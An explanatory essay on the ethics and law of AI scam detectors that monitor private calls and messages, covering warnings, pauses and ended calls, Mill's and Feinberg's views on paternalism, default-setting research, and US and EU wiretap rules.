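# Consent and paternalism when protective AI intervenes in private calls and messages

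## What protective AI does in private calls and messages

Protective AI is software that monitors a person's phone calls or messages to protect them from harm, most often fraud. It runs on ordinary phones and messaging apps. When it finds signs of a scam, it may show a warning, delay the user, or cut off the contact. Spam filters have done related work for years, but they mostly judge a caller or sender before the conversation starts, whereas protective AI judges the conversation as it happens. The question of consent and paternalism is how far such software may intervene in a private conversation for the good of someone who has not asked for help or has refused it.

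### A call from the bank

A woman is on the phone with a man who says he works for her bank. He knows her name and address, and he asks her to move her savings to another account today. He may be a fraudster trying to get the money into his own account or an accomplice's. Or he may really work for the bank and be asking because her fixed-term savings account matures this afternoon. Unless she picks a new one, the money will go into an account that pays almost no interest. She cannot tell from his voice whether he is genuine, and the software on her phone starts with no more information than she has.

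Suppose the phone buzzes and shows a message that the call may be a scam. If the man is a fraudster, the message alerts her to what he is trying to hide, and she may hang up. But he is still on the line, and he can tell her that the bank's own security check sets off such messages. If he is genuine, she briefly distrusts him, asks some awkward questions, and perhaps rings back on the number printed on her card, and the savings move an hour late.

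A forced pause goes further by stopping the user from continuing for thirty seconds when she opens her banking app during a call. Fraudsters rely on hurrying their victims, and the pause reduces that pressure, though the fraudster can keep talking throughout. If the caller is genuine, the pause delays her by half a minute and may slightly insult him.

The great advantage of having the phone end the call is that it works even when the victim completely believes the fraudster, although he can ring again from another number. If the caller is a genuine bank employee, however, the customer may miss the deadline because the phone cut the call off. The software has then overruled a decision that was hers to make, with no benefit to her.

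The three responses are increasingly restrictive. A warning gives the user information and changes nothing else. An interruption forces a delay, after which the user may continue. A block prevents the contact or the action, and it can do so without affecting the call itself. *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026) describes restrictions on which phone settings users can change during a call with an unknown contact. Android already stopped them from switching on accessibility services, which can let an app control the screen, and from switching off its malware scanner. In December 2026 Google added the developer options, because scammers talk victims through changing these settings.

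### How software recognises a scam as it unfolds

On a call, speech recognition software first turns both voices into a running transcript. A messaging app can skip this step. A language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret what a passage means, then reads the conversation so far and scores how closely it resembles a scam. If the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts the user. Otherwise, the model keeps reading.

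Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *AI-in-the-Loop* for a research system that follows text chats. They treat a conversation as a series of exchanges C₁, C₂, C₃, …, each with one message from the suspected scammer and one from the possible victim. At each exchange *t*, the model produces a risk score R*ₜ* between 0 and 1, and the system flags the conversation once R*ₜ* reaches a threshold τ that the designers fix in advance. The score is cumulative, so a remark that would mean little by itself can raise it considerably because of earlier exchanges.

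The scores in this example are invented. The woman's call scores 0.10 when the man introduces himself as a member of the bank's security team, 0.35 when he mentions a suspicious payment, 0.75 when he asks her to move her savings to a "safe account", and 0.95 when he tells her to say nothing to the staff at her branch. With τ at 0.9, the alert comes after the fourth remark, when she may already have her banking app open. With τ at 0.7, it comes after the third, but the system also flags the genuine employee. His call scores 0.10 when he greets her, 0.40 when he says her account matures today, and 0.72 when he advises her to move the money before five o'clock.

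An intervention against a genuine call or message is a false alarm. Raising the threshold τ reduces false alarms, but more alerts then come late or never. The model does not determine the right τ, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and that depends on what the software does when it intervenes. A designer has reason to require a higher score for ending a call than for showing a notice.

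The AI relies on what people say, so it can only alert the user once the scammer has said something incriminating. Blocking him before the phone rings would be better, but Google's 2025 post *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains why filters often fail to do this. Many scams start harmlessly and turn dangerous midway, as when a friendly text exchange gradually leads to a request for money or a move to another app. Phone scammers also "spoof" their numbers, making a trusted company's number appear on the victim's screen. In both cases, a filter that checks only the number or the first message has little evidence of a scam.

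### Scam Detection on Google's phones

Google's Scam Detection for calls works this way, though most of the world's phone owners cannot use it. Google began testing it on Pixel phones in the United States in late 2024. Sharma reports that at the start of December 2026 it was available on eligible Pixels in 15 markets, with Singapore, Indonesia and Poland among the recent additions. It is also available on select Samsung Galaxy phones in the United States, Canada, India and Japan. According to Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, Pixel owners need a Pixel 6 or later in the United States and a Pixel 9 or later in the other listed countries. The phone must also have a SIM card from a supported country and be in a supported country at the time.

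The call feature is off by default, so those who can use it must first switch it on. The version that reads texts in Google Messages is on unless the user turns it off. Google's reason for the difference is that call audio is more ephemeral than messages, which the phone stores anyway. This reason has some force, because people tend to expect spoken words to vanish. But the defaults also affect consent, since anyone whose phone warns them during a call has at some point asked for such warnings, whereas a Google Messages user may get one without having heard of the setting.

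The feature runs only on calls that "could potentially be scams", and never on calls with people in the user's contacts. Google does not explain in its announcements how the feature selects these calls. The exemption for contacts keeps the software out of calls with family and friends, but a fraudster who spoofs a number that the woman has saved under her bank's name would presumably be treated as a contact too. A separate Google feature, fake call detection, deals with callers who impersonate someone in the user's contacts. According to Sharma, it has flagged more than one million suspected fake calls since June 2026.

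All the analysis takes place on the phone. Pixel 9 and later models use Gemini Nano, a version of Google's Gemini small enough to run on a phone, while older Pixels use simpler machine-learning models that performed worse in Google's tests. Google says the phone does not store the audio or transcript or send them anywhere. Not all protective AI works this way. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an optional Google Messages setting that uses larger Gemini models in the cloud to assess messages from unknown senders. Google says encryption and an isolated processing environment prevent anyone, including Google, from seeing the content.

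When the likelihood of a scam "is high", according to the help page, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a notice that the call may be a scam, with a button to end it. Google does not give a number for "high", so outsiders cannot tell where it has set the threshold. It gives the example of a caller who asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery. If the user does nothing, the call continues.

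Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a 2026 post, describes a case very close to the woman's. An IT professional in California took a call that seemed to come from his bank. The number looked right, and the caller knew his name and address and told him about a suspicious charge. He stayed on the line longer than he normally would have. When the warning appeared, he hung up, opened his banking app and found no such charge. Google chose this story to promote its product, so it doesn't show how often warnings succeed. It does show that a warning is meant to let people check by a route the caller doesn't control and decide for themselves, as this man did.

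### From warnings to ended calls

Other products intervene more strongly. WhatsApp's Scam Alert, an optional check that runs on the user's phone (Meta, 2026), now pauses the chat when it shows a warning, according to *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts* (Pogorelec, 2026). Apple and Google both offer tools that blur images that appear to contain nudity until the recipient chooses to look. Android imposes a thirty-second wait in certain banking situations (Google, *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*). It also ends some calls under a scheme named "verified financial calls", which Google announced in *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026).

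| System | What sets it off | What happens | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Scam Detection for calls | A model finds a call from a non-contact very likely to be a scam | Sound, vibration and a notice; the call continues | Warn |
| WhatsApp Scam Alert | A model matches a non-contact's message to known scam patterns | A warning that pauses the chat until the user decides | Warn, with a short interruption |
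| Blurring of nude images | A model detects likely nudity in a picture | The picture stays blurred until the user opts to see it | Interrupt |
| Android's pause during banking calls | The user opens a participating financial app while sharing the screen on a call with an unsaved number | A warning and a 30-second wait | Interrupt |
| Android's verified financial calls | The bank's app reports that the bank is not calling, or the bank never calls from that number | The phone ends the call | Block |

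The kind of evidence behind the interventions changes from the top of the table to the bottom. Scam Detection and Scam Alert rely on a model's estimate of what a conversation means. The thirty-second pause relies on facts the phone can establish without interpreting the conversation: an open app, a shared screen, an unsaved number. The ended call relies on information from the bank. None of these five systems ends a call because a model classified the conversation as suspicious. A phone that did so would combine the strongest intervention with the least certain kind of evidence, and much of the argument about blocking is about whether anyone should build one.

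Hossain and colleagues designed a system in which an AI can answer the scammer in the user's place. Once the risk score passes a threshold, the system alerts the user and, if she agrees, the AI takes over the chat and writes as though it were her. It drafts several replies and ranks them by how well each would keep the scammer talking, with a penalty for any risk of giving away personal information. A hard limit removes the riskiest drafts, and a further threshold determines whether it is still safe to continue as the scammer's behaviour escalates. People who do this by hand call it scambaiting, and the aim is to waste the scammer's time and learn his methods.

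Of the 148 people the team surveyed, 74% responded positively to the idea of AI-based defence against scams. The team recruited them through Facebook, Instagram and a website where people report scams, and most were between 21 and 30, so the results are a poor guide to what the general public, and older people in particular, would accept. The scheme requires the user's consent at the moment when it matters, but not the consent of the person at the other end. If the woman's caller were a real bank employee writing to her by chat, he would be advising a machine that was posing as his customer.

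Google already sells a milder version of this idea, Call Screen, which answers unknown callers before the user picks up. Sharma reports that on Pixel 11 phones in the United States, it can now ask vague callers follow-up questions. Unlike the research system, it is meant to find out who is calling, and the user can read a live transcript before deciding whether to answer.

### Why designers turned to the conversation

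Reported fraud losses explain much of the interest in these products. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, in some 3 million reports, according to congressional testimony by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Investment scams accounted for the largest share, $7.9 billion. Imposter scams, in which the criminal pretends to be a bank, a company, an official or someone else the victim would trust, accounted for $3.5 billion and produced more reports than any other kind of fraud. In a separate release, the FTC said reported losses to imposters had nearly tripled since 2020. Some of the costliest cases begin with a false security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades victims to move their money to "protect" it. These victims often lose all the money they can access.

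The FBI's own count of internet crime for 2025 lists $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud, $2.1 billion to fake technical and customer support, $929 million to romance and confidence scams and $797.9 million to people posing as government officials. AARP, the American association for older people, points out that the two agencies' data overlap, so adding their totals would count some losses twice. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 of the complaints the FBI received in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses above $893 million. Scammers now use cloned voices, among other tools.

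These figures include only reported losses, and many victims never report. The true total isn't known precisely, but the FTC has estimated that American consumers' losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is the top of the FTC's range and more than fifteen times the losses reported for 2024.

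British statistics are smaller but more useful here, because they separate payments that a criminal makes from payments that the victim makes. The second kind is called authorised push payment fraud, which the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) defines as tricking someone into sending money to a fraudster who is posing as a genuine payee. UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, reports that losses of this kind rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses to unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell by 5% to £703.4 million.

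A bank can usually detect a thief with a stolen card by a wrong password, a strange device or a purchase in another country. The woman in the example passes these checks because she is the real customer, using her own phone and password, and she confirms the payment when the app asks. The bank may notice that the sum is large or the payee new, but the same is true when people buy a car. Her payment is a fraud because the man on the phone has deceived her about who will receive the money. The best evidence of this is what he says during the call, which the bank does not hear but her phone can.

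UK Finance traces 17% of authorised fraud cases, but 28% of the losses, to telephone networks. That works out to an average loss of about £3,800 per case, compared with roughly £1,100 for cases that begin online.

The same figures give reason to doubt that listening to calls would solve the problem. The "safe account" trick, which the woman may be facing, is in decline in Britain, where losses to criminals who impersonate banks, the police and similar bodies fell by 12% in 2025. Losses rose for investment fraud, up 40% to £221.5 million, and romance fraud, up 23% to £39.2 million. These scams also work through conversation, but the conversation can last for weeks, and by the end the scammer may well be among the victim's contacts, whom Scam Detection does not monitor. Purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, made up 71% of all cases. They may involve hardly any conversation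 to analyse, and UK Finance's proposed remedy is for online marketplaces to verify their sellers.

### Paternalism and the three parties

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without that person's consent, for that person's own good. If the woman switched on Scam Detection last year and it now warns her, she has consented and can still do as she likes, so an opponent of paternalism has little to object to. If her phone ends the call under a setting she never saw, it clearly interferes without her consent. If a company ends the call mainly to avoid refunding her, that isn't paternalism, whatever the message on the screen says, and it would need a different defence.

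Philosophers divide paternalism by the kind of choice it overrides. Soft paternalism is the view that interference is justified only when the choice is not voluntary, for example because somebody has deceived the person. The woman believes she is moving her savings to a safe account of her own, so she has not chosen to give them to a stranger, and a soft paternalist can argue that stopping the transfer protects her real choice. Hard paternalism is the view that even an informed and voluntary choice may be overridden for the person's own good. Suppose she has read and understood the warning, thinks the man is quite likely a crook, and wants to take the risk anyway. A hard paternalist might still stop her, while a soft paternalist has to let her go ahead.

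The distinction between soft and hard paternalism concerns what entitles the software to act, so it is independent of the scale from warning to blocking, which measures how strongly the software acts. Soft paternalism can justify a drastic step, such as ending a call with a fraudster whom the victim trusts completely. But if the software imposes even a few seconds' delay on a well-informed adult who objects, the delay needs a hard paternalist justification.

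The soft paternalist view is hard to apply in practice because it makes everything depend on the user's state of mind, while the detector estimates whether the caller is a fraudster. A risk score of 0.95 therefore doesn't directly measure what the user has understood. Fraud and misunderstanding usually go together, but some people knowingly keep a scammer on the line for fun, and others are confused about an honest payment.

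The other person in her call or chat, here called the correspondent, also has something at stake. He may be a criminal, whose wish to finish the fraud deserves no weight. But he may also be an honest bank employee, in which case a machine has analysed his words and may have labelled him a probable scammer or cut him off. Her consent to Scam Detection does not count as his, and the interference is not paternalistic towards him because it is not for his own good. Any burden on him must therefore be justified by how it helps her or the potential victims of other callers.

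The third party is the provider, the company that builds and runs the software. It wants its customers to be safe and to trust it, and it also has financial interests. Britain has required reimbursement of many victims of authorised fraud since October 2024. Across the wider range of payments that UK Finance tracks, banks returned £354.3 million in 2025, or 61% of the losses. The banks now want technology and telecommunications firms to have enforceable duties too and to contribute financially. A phone maker that had to share the cost of every missed scam would have a reason to lower its threshold and interrupt more often, including more interruptions for people who were in no danger.

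## The case for warning only, and only with consent

On the most restrained view of protective AI, it may only give a competent adult information, and only if that adult has chosen to run it. If a woman is on the phone with someone who claims to be from her bank, she decides who listens to the call and, if a warning appears, whether to believe it. She may lose her savings as a result, and people who hold this view accept that risk.

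John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Society may compel a competent adult in order to prevent harm to other people, but "his own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Mill thought that anyone who sees a neighbour about to do something foolish has good reason to argue and even plead with him, so long as the neighbour makes the final decision. A notice on a phone screen fits that description, but a thirty-second lock on a banking app does not, because it stops the user from acting during that time whether or not she is persuaded.

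Mill argued, in part, that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong about a particular person. When the public interferes in purely personal conduct, Mill wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". A scam detector has the same weakness, because it has learned how scams usually sound but has no record of the fixed-term account that really does mature this afternoon. The argument is weaker when a fraudster has misled the woman about her circumstances. Mill made an exception for a man who steps on to an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, and the case for interrupting builds on that exception.

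Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, compared a person to a country. Other governments have no right to run Peru, even if they think they could do it better, so his argument does not depend on who knows best. *Harm to Self* (1986) develops this idea in full, holding that no violation of sovereignty is trivial and that nobody may weigh sovereignty against the benefits of interfering. On this view, a thirty-second delay imposed on a well-informed adult who objects violates that person's sovereignty, however much money such delays save. Feinberg protected only voluntary choices in this way, so a soft paternalist can accept his account and still ask whether a deceived person is choosing voluntarily.

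Neither argument explains why a warning needs consent. Software can warn the woman only if it has been following her call, and that listening needs her consent. A friend at the kitchen table can say "that sounds like a scam" without asking permission, because she has already let the friend sit there. Feinberg described a domain within which each person is sovereign, and control over who listens to a private conversation is plausibly part of it.

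Consent alone does not limit the software to warnings. A user could ask her phone in advance to end any call that is very probably a fraud, and Mill's harm principle gives nobody a reason to refuse her. Supporters of a warning-only rule reply that she may change her mind during the call. If the phone hung up anyway, it would enforce her earlier decision over her present one.

### Control as the companies describe it

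Google and Meta both describe their optional scanners as under the user's control. When Google (2024) launched Scam Detection for calls, it told users "you're always in control", and a later Google post promised "total control". Meta calls WhatsApp's Scam Alert "a user-controlled tool". A user who sees a warning can block or report the sender, continue the chat, or mark it as trusted, which stops Scam Alert from flagging it again.

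Feinberg distinguished a sovereign state, which governs itself by right, from a region whose self-government is a privilege that the state granted and can take back. A user who relies on a settings switch is in the region's position. Google shipped call detection switched off and text detection switched on, and could reverse either choice in an update. Anyone who believes that users have a right to decide therefore has reason to want that right in law, where a company cannot withdraw it.

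### Testing a settings switch

Turning on a switch counts as valid consent only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, can refuse without penalty, agrees to one particular thing, and can change her mind later. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, sets much the same conditions and adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Google gives reasonably good information to people who read its help page. They learn that the analysis stays on the phone, that the phone stores nothing, and that detection is not 100% accurate. They do not learn the error rate, so they cannot tell whether to expect a false alarm once a year or once a week. Most people don't read such pages, however. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020) asked 543 people to sign up for a made-up social network. About 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause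 in the terms of service that gave away their first-born child as payment. A plain sentence beside the switch would inform more users than a thorough help page.

Consent to Scam Detection is also freely given at present, since a Pixel works normally without it. That would change if a bank refused to refund customers who had left it off, or if an employer required it, because users who refused would then lose more than the protection.

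Whether the consent is specific depends on the product. The switch for calls controls one feature, but in Google Messages, Scam Detection is part of a broader setting named Spam Protection, and Google tells users who don't want Scam Detection to turn off the whole setting. A user therefore can't have the phone filter junk texts without also letting it monitor her conversations with strangers.

Revocability is the condition of consent that the switches meet best. A Pixel owner can turn detection off for a single call from the in-call menu, or for all calls in the settings, and WhatsApp users can turn Scam Alert off whenever they like. But this ease also lets a fraudster who knows the menu talk a victim through turning detection off. Android already protects its malware scanner against this tactic.

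Call detection passes these tests fairly well, apart from the missing error rate. Text detection has a more basic problem because it is on by default. In the *Planet49* case of 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent to cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors. By that standard, a Google Messages user who has never opened the settings has not consented to text detection.

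### When the model starts looking for more

A user turns on a protection once, but the software keeps changing afterward. Google's protections for texts first focused on job and delivery scams. In 2025 the company extended them to conversations that gradually turn fraudulent, and iPhone in Canada's *Google Unveils Major Android 2025 Security and Scam Protection Updates* (2025) reported that they expanded again that May to cover cryptocurrency and technical support scams, among others. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (2025) describes the feature as "always improving". WhatsApp downloads its model only after the user opts in, but Meta designed it so that new versions, with better coverage of emerging scams, can arrive without an app update. Meta publishes a record of every version, which helps researchers notice changes, but its description includes no step at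 which the user agrees to them.

It would be silly to require fresh consent for every version of a protective AI. Someone who hires a guard against burglars does not sign a new contract when burglars start using different tools. But the guard would need new permission to report on guests' politics, because the householder never agreed to that and might well have refused.

A workable rule is that old consent covers a new model unless the change would give a reasonable user a new reason to refuse. Detecting another kind of fraud would not require new consent. Users would need to be asked again if the model also looked for signs of suicidal thoughts or extremist views, sent content to a server, began monitoring calls with family members, or ended calls it used to only warn about. The hardest case is a lower alarm threshold, which keeps the same purpose but interrupts more genuine calls. Because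 Google never told users how many false alarms to expect, it is hard to say when the number exceeds what they agreed to.

### Defaults and the people who never open the settings

A well-documented drawback of opt-in rules is that many people never opt in. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. After a similar time in the job, about 37% of employees who had to sign up themselves had joined, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% who remained donors when donation was the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect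 of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for such a simple change. The effect varied widely, though, and a few defaults had no effect or backfired.

None of these studies were about phone scams, and Google's launch posts do not report how many eligible owners have turned call detection on. But if the gap is similar to the one in these studies, a strict opt-in rule leaves four or five users in ten without a protection they would have kept if it were on by default.

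Critics of the consent position add that a rule meant to respect everyone's judgement would mostly protect the people who need it least. People who switch on a scam detector have already thought about scams and can use a settings menu. Those who leave it off probably include many who are sure they would never fall for a scam and many who find phones confusing. This inference is plausible, but it can't be confirmed without figures on who uses the feature.

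Defenders of consent have a good reply, which is to make everyone choose. Most people who fail to opt in have not refused anything, because they have never considered the matter, and respecting their decisions does not require a default that stops them from making one. In Johnson and Goldstein's study, 79% of a third group, who had to choose without a default, agreed to donate their organs, nearly as many as under the opt-out form. Carroll and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, found that requiring a company's new employees to choose raised enrolment in its savings plan by 28 percentage points over an opt-in system. Phone set-up could likewise require the owner to answer yes or no to scam detection.

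People setting up a new phone tap through a dozen consent screens, so their answers may be hasty. It might work better to ask for consent after the first long call from an unknown number, while the owner still remembers it. Some people would still say no, and some of them would later lose money, but on this view only the fraudster would have wronged them.

### The correspondent has not agreed

The argument so far covers only the woman's consent, and she cannot consent for the caller. Feinberg conceded that the boundaries of a person's domain are obscure and controversial. They are hard to draw for a phone call because it lies within both people's domains.

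If protective AI needed consent from both people in a conversation, any fraudster could block it by refusing. Defenders of a consent requirement must therefore either give up on detecting fraud or explain why the user's consent is enough.

In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally allows interception if one party to the conversation consents. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that this consent is not enough if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). About a dozen states, including California, require the consent of all parties, at least for confidential conversations.

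The one-party rule reflects the fact that anyone who talks to another person risks having their words repeated. The all-party rule reflects a difference between repeating a conversation and letting someone else hear it live. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had asked a lawyer to listen on an extension while she spoke to her estranged husband. California's Supreme Court held that the husband could sue the lawyer. The court reasoned that people expect the other person may pass on what they said, but do not expect an unannounced listener on the line, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". A scam detector that the user has invited on to the call looks uncomfortably like an unannounced listener.

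### The California suits over AI on the line

The 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) lets people claim $5,000 per violation, which has made it attractive to lawyers who sue AI companies. Section 631 prohibits intercepting messages in transit without authorisation. Section 632 prohibits eavesdropping on or recording confidential conversations without everyone's consent, and section 632.7 prohibits recording certain calls involving mobile or cordless phones.

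The best-known suit is *Ambriz v. Google*. Misael Ambriz had called Verizon's customer service line, which used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI to transcribe calls as they happened and suggest replies to staff. Google argued that it had merely supplied a tool, like a tape recorder. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) describes the two tests that courts have applied to this argument. Under the "extension" test, a software provider that does not receive the data is an extension of the company using the software. Under the "capability" test, a provider that could use the data for its own benefit is a third party and needs consent, even if it never uses the data that way.

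In June 2024 the court dismissed the first version of the complaint under an exemption for telephone companies, though its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* let Ambriz try again. In February 2025 the court applied the capability test to an amended complaint and allowed the suit to go ahead. It ruled that the allegations would amount to a violation if true, but did not decide whether they were true.

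More than a year later, the two sides were still arguing over whether the complaint should be dismissed. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that Google cannot rely on the privacy policies of the companies it serves for consent. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026) reports that Google replied on September 10, asking the court to dismiss a third amended complaint. MLex does not name the case, but the product and the claims match.

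Other courts have split. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes a November 2025 California ruling that applied the capability test against Invoca, whose software spots phrases and detects callers' moods. In January 2026 an Illinois federal court dismissed a suit, brought only under federal law, over RingCentral's AI phone service. It reasoned that analysing calls was part of the service RingCentral sold and so fell within its ordinary course of business. *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law*, by Dialpad's lawyers at Keker, Van Nest & Peters, reports that a state court in San Francisco held Dialpad, another phone provider, immune under CIPA itself for similar reasons.

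In all these cases a company ran the AI and an ordinary caller was the unsuspecting correspondent. Protective AI reverses the roles. The closest parallel is *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a pending suit over a meeting assistant that transcribes through the user's microphone and speakers, so no visible bot joins the meeting. According to Bleicher and Landis, the plaintiff argues that people cannot consent to a listener they don't know about. The plaintiff also relies on the exception in federal law, arguing that if using Granola violates CIPA, the user's consent no longer protects the company. If a court agreed, the one-party rule would offer little protection in any state that requires everyone's consent.

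### Whether analysis that stores nothing is interception

Unlike these products, Google's scam detector for calls keeps the audio and the transcript on the phone. Google receives neither, so the extension test favours it. It also can't train a model on words it never receives, so the capability test seems to favour it too, unless a court counts Google's power to change the software later.

But California's Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* that section 632.7 of CIPA applies to the people on the call as well as to third parties, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper. A user might therefore be liable for running the detector herself. Section 632.7 requires a recording, and it is unclear whether a transcript that exists for a few seconds in a phone's memory counts as one. Section 631 requires no recording and covers attempts to learn the meaning of a message in transit, which fairly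 describes what a scam detector does. In *Ambriz*, the court rejected Google's argument that software is not a "person" who can learn anything, but the software in that case was operating on Google's behalf. When a detector runs on the user's own phone, only the user learns anything, and she was entitled to hear the call anyway. That seems the strongest argument that no interception has taken place, but none of these rulings settles the question.

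The wording of old statutes can also make the answer depend on the equipment a caller uses. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies facing such suits, reports a June 2026 ruling that section 632.7 does not reach call centres whose staff talk through computers. Under that ruling, the section would not protect the woman's caller if he is using a computer in the bank's call centre, but it might if he rings from his mobile, even though his moral claim is the same in both cases.

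European law raises a similar question. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to ban listening to or intercepting communications "by persons other than users, without the consent of the users concerned". The rule has covered messaging apps such as WhatsApp since December 2020, and the plural "users" suggests that everyone in the conversation must agree. But a woman who runs a detector on her own phone is one of the users, so the ban applies only if Google or Meta counts as the listener instead of her. A separate rule requires a company to get the device owner's consent before reading information from the device, unless the owner has asked for a service that strictly needs it. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on these rules, has applied this one to results that software computes on the device and then sends back. WhatsApp may therefore need consent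 to collect anonymous counts of the warnings it has shown, which it can get through an opt-in. This second rule requires only the device owner's consent, so it doesn't protect the other person in the conversation.

*More on Google listening to phone calls*, a post on the Privacy Forum mailing list, treats this uncertainty as a danger in itself. The author fears that on-device scanning will blur the line between strict wiretap law and the much looser rules for computer data, until software routinely scans every call.

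### A beep or a silent warning

If the law does not settle what the user owes her correspondent, the norms of ordinary conversation may help. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Helen Nissenbaum develops a theory of contextual integrity, on which privacy is respected when information flows according to the norms of its setting. These norms specify whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. For example, a doctor may pass a patient's information to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. On this theory, a practice that breaks such a norm is presumed wrong, though its defenders can try to show that it serves the purposes of the setting better than the norm did.

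By this measure, on-device detection changes little. The caller's words still reach only the customer. Live captions for a deaf customer also require software to transcribe everything the caller says, and hardly anyone would call that eavesdropping. The detector adds a judgement about the caller, but when a stranger rings about money, people already expect the customer to be suspicious and perhaps to ask someone else's opinion. Analysis in the cloud is harder to defend, because the caller's words then reach a machine the customer does not own.

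The setting can also change within a call. Suppose an old school friend calls from a new number to say that she has cancer. Because the phone treats her as an unknown caller, software may examine something she meant for only one person to hear. Google's exemption for saved contacts respects the norm in most calls between friends, but it doesn't cover her new number.

It matters whether the other person knows about the check. Google's detector beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes after that to let participants know it is on. WhatsApp shows its warning only to the user, and Meta doesn't mention any notice to the other person that a check is taking place.

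A beep is a poor way to give notice, because the school friend who hears it may think that her line is faulty. In *Smith v. LoanMe*, the lender sounded a tone three seconds into the call and never explained it, according to Akin Gump's *California Supreme Court Increases Privacy Protections for Covered Cellular Communications*. Smith hung up after 18 seconds and later sued over the recording. The California Supreme Court did not decide whether the tone was adequate notice. Even spoken notices attract complaints. Bleicher and Landis describe a suit against SoundHound, whose AI answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. The plaintiff heard that the call "will be recorded", but she argues that this did not tell her an AI company would use her words for its own purposes.

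The beep does give the woman something to ask about, however, and a fraudster hears it too. He may hang up, which is good for her. He may also avoid incriminating phrases, tell her that the beep is the bank's own recording tone, or ask her to continue on another app. He can also tell which phones have no detector, because they don't beep. Dialling another number takes him almost no effort, so as long as few phones have the feature, some of the fraud it prevents will probably shift to other people.

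WhatsApp avoids all this by staying silent, but innocent correspondents then learn nothing. That does them less harm in a chat than on a call, because anyone who sends a text knows that the recipient can keep it and show it to a friend. Granola's invisibility is harder to excuse because Granola transcribes speech.

Both designs would be better if they told the correspondent that software is examining his words, but not that it has just flagged him. An innocent person has a fair claim to know about the examination, so that he can say less or write a letter. He has a much weaker claim to know about the flag, and a fraudster could use that knowledge just when the woman needs to think. Google's beep is a poor way to disclose the listening, and a short spoken announcement would do it properly. WhatsApp could tell all its users that people outside their contacts may run a scam check on their messages.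 Honest senders would then know that their messages might be checked, and a fraudster would still not know which of his chats the software was checking.

A bank employee who hears such an announcement has not consented, because his job requires him to finish the call. The use of protective AI must therefore be justified to him on the grounds that it takes very little from him and may spare his customer a great deal of harm. This justification holds only if false alarms are rare and cause little trouble.

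## The case for interrupting someone who is being deceived

An honest caller loses very little if his customer has to wait half a minute before using her banking app. The delay is harder to justify to the customer, who is an adult and did not ask for it. The usual justification is soft paternalism. Its best-known illustration, stopping a man who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, comes from Mill's *On Liberty*, which also makes the classic case against paternalism.

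### Mill's bridge

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill imagines someone about to cross a bridge that others know is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty. Liberty, for Mill, means doing what one wants, and "he does not desire to fall into the river". The bystander presumes this because it is true of nearly everyone, but the walker can correct him. If the walker learns of the danger and still wants to cross, Mill leaves the decision to him.

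Mill's bridge example justifies seizing a person only when the bridge is known to be unsafe and there is no time to warn him. When danger is possible but not certain, Mill allows a warning but not force, because only the person himself can judge whether the risk is worth taking. A scam detector can always be wrong, and a phone can show a notice instantly, so Mill's rule would seem to allow only the notice.

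Mill argues that someone facing a possible but uncertain danger should only be warned, unless they are a child, delirious, or in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". That last description fits a woman well when a man who will not stop talking has just told her that a thief is emptying her account. The case for interrupting her rests more on this exception than on Mill's example of stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge.

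### Feinberg's test of voluntariness

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, turned Mill's remarks into a general principle. His version of soft paternalism also lets the state step in temporarily to find out whether a choice is voluntary. He was writing about the law, so a phone maker can apply the principle only by analogy. Temporary intervention is the part useful for software, because it allows a brief interruption before anyone knows whether the person has made a mistake.

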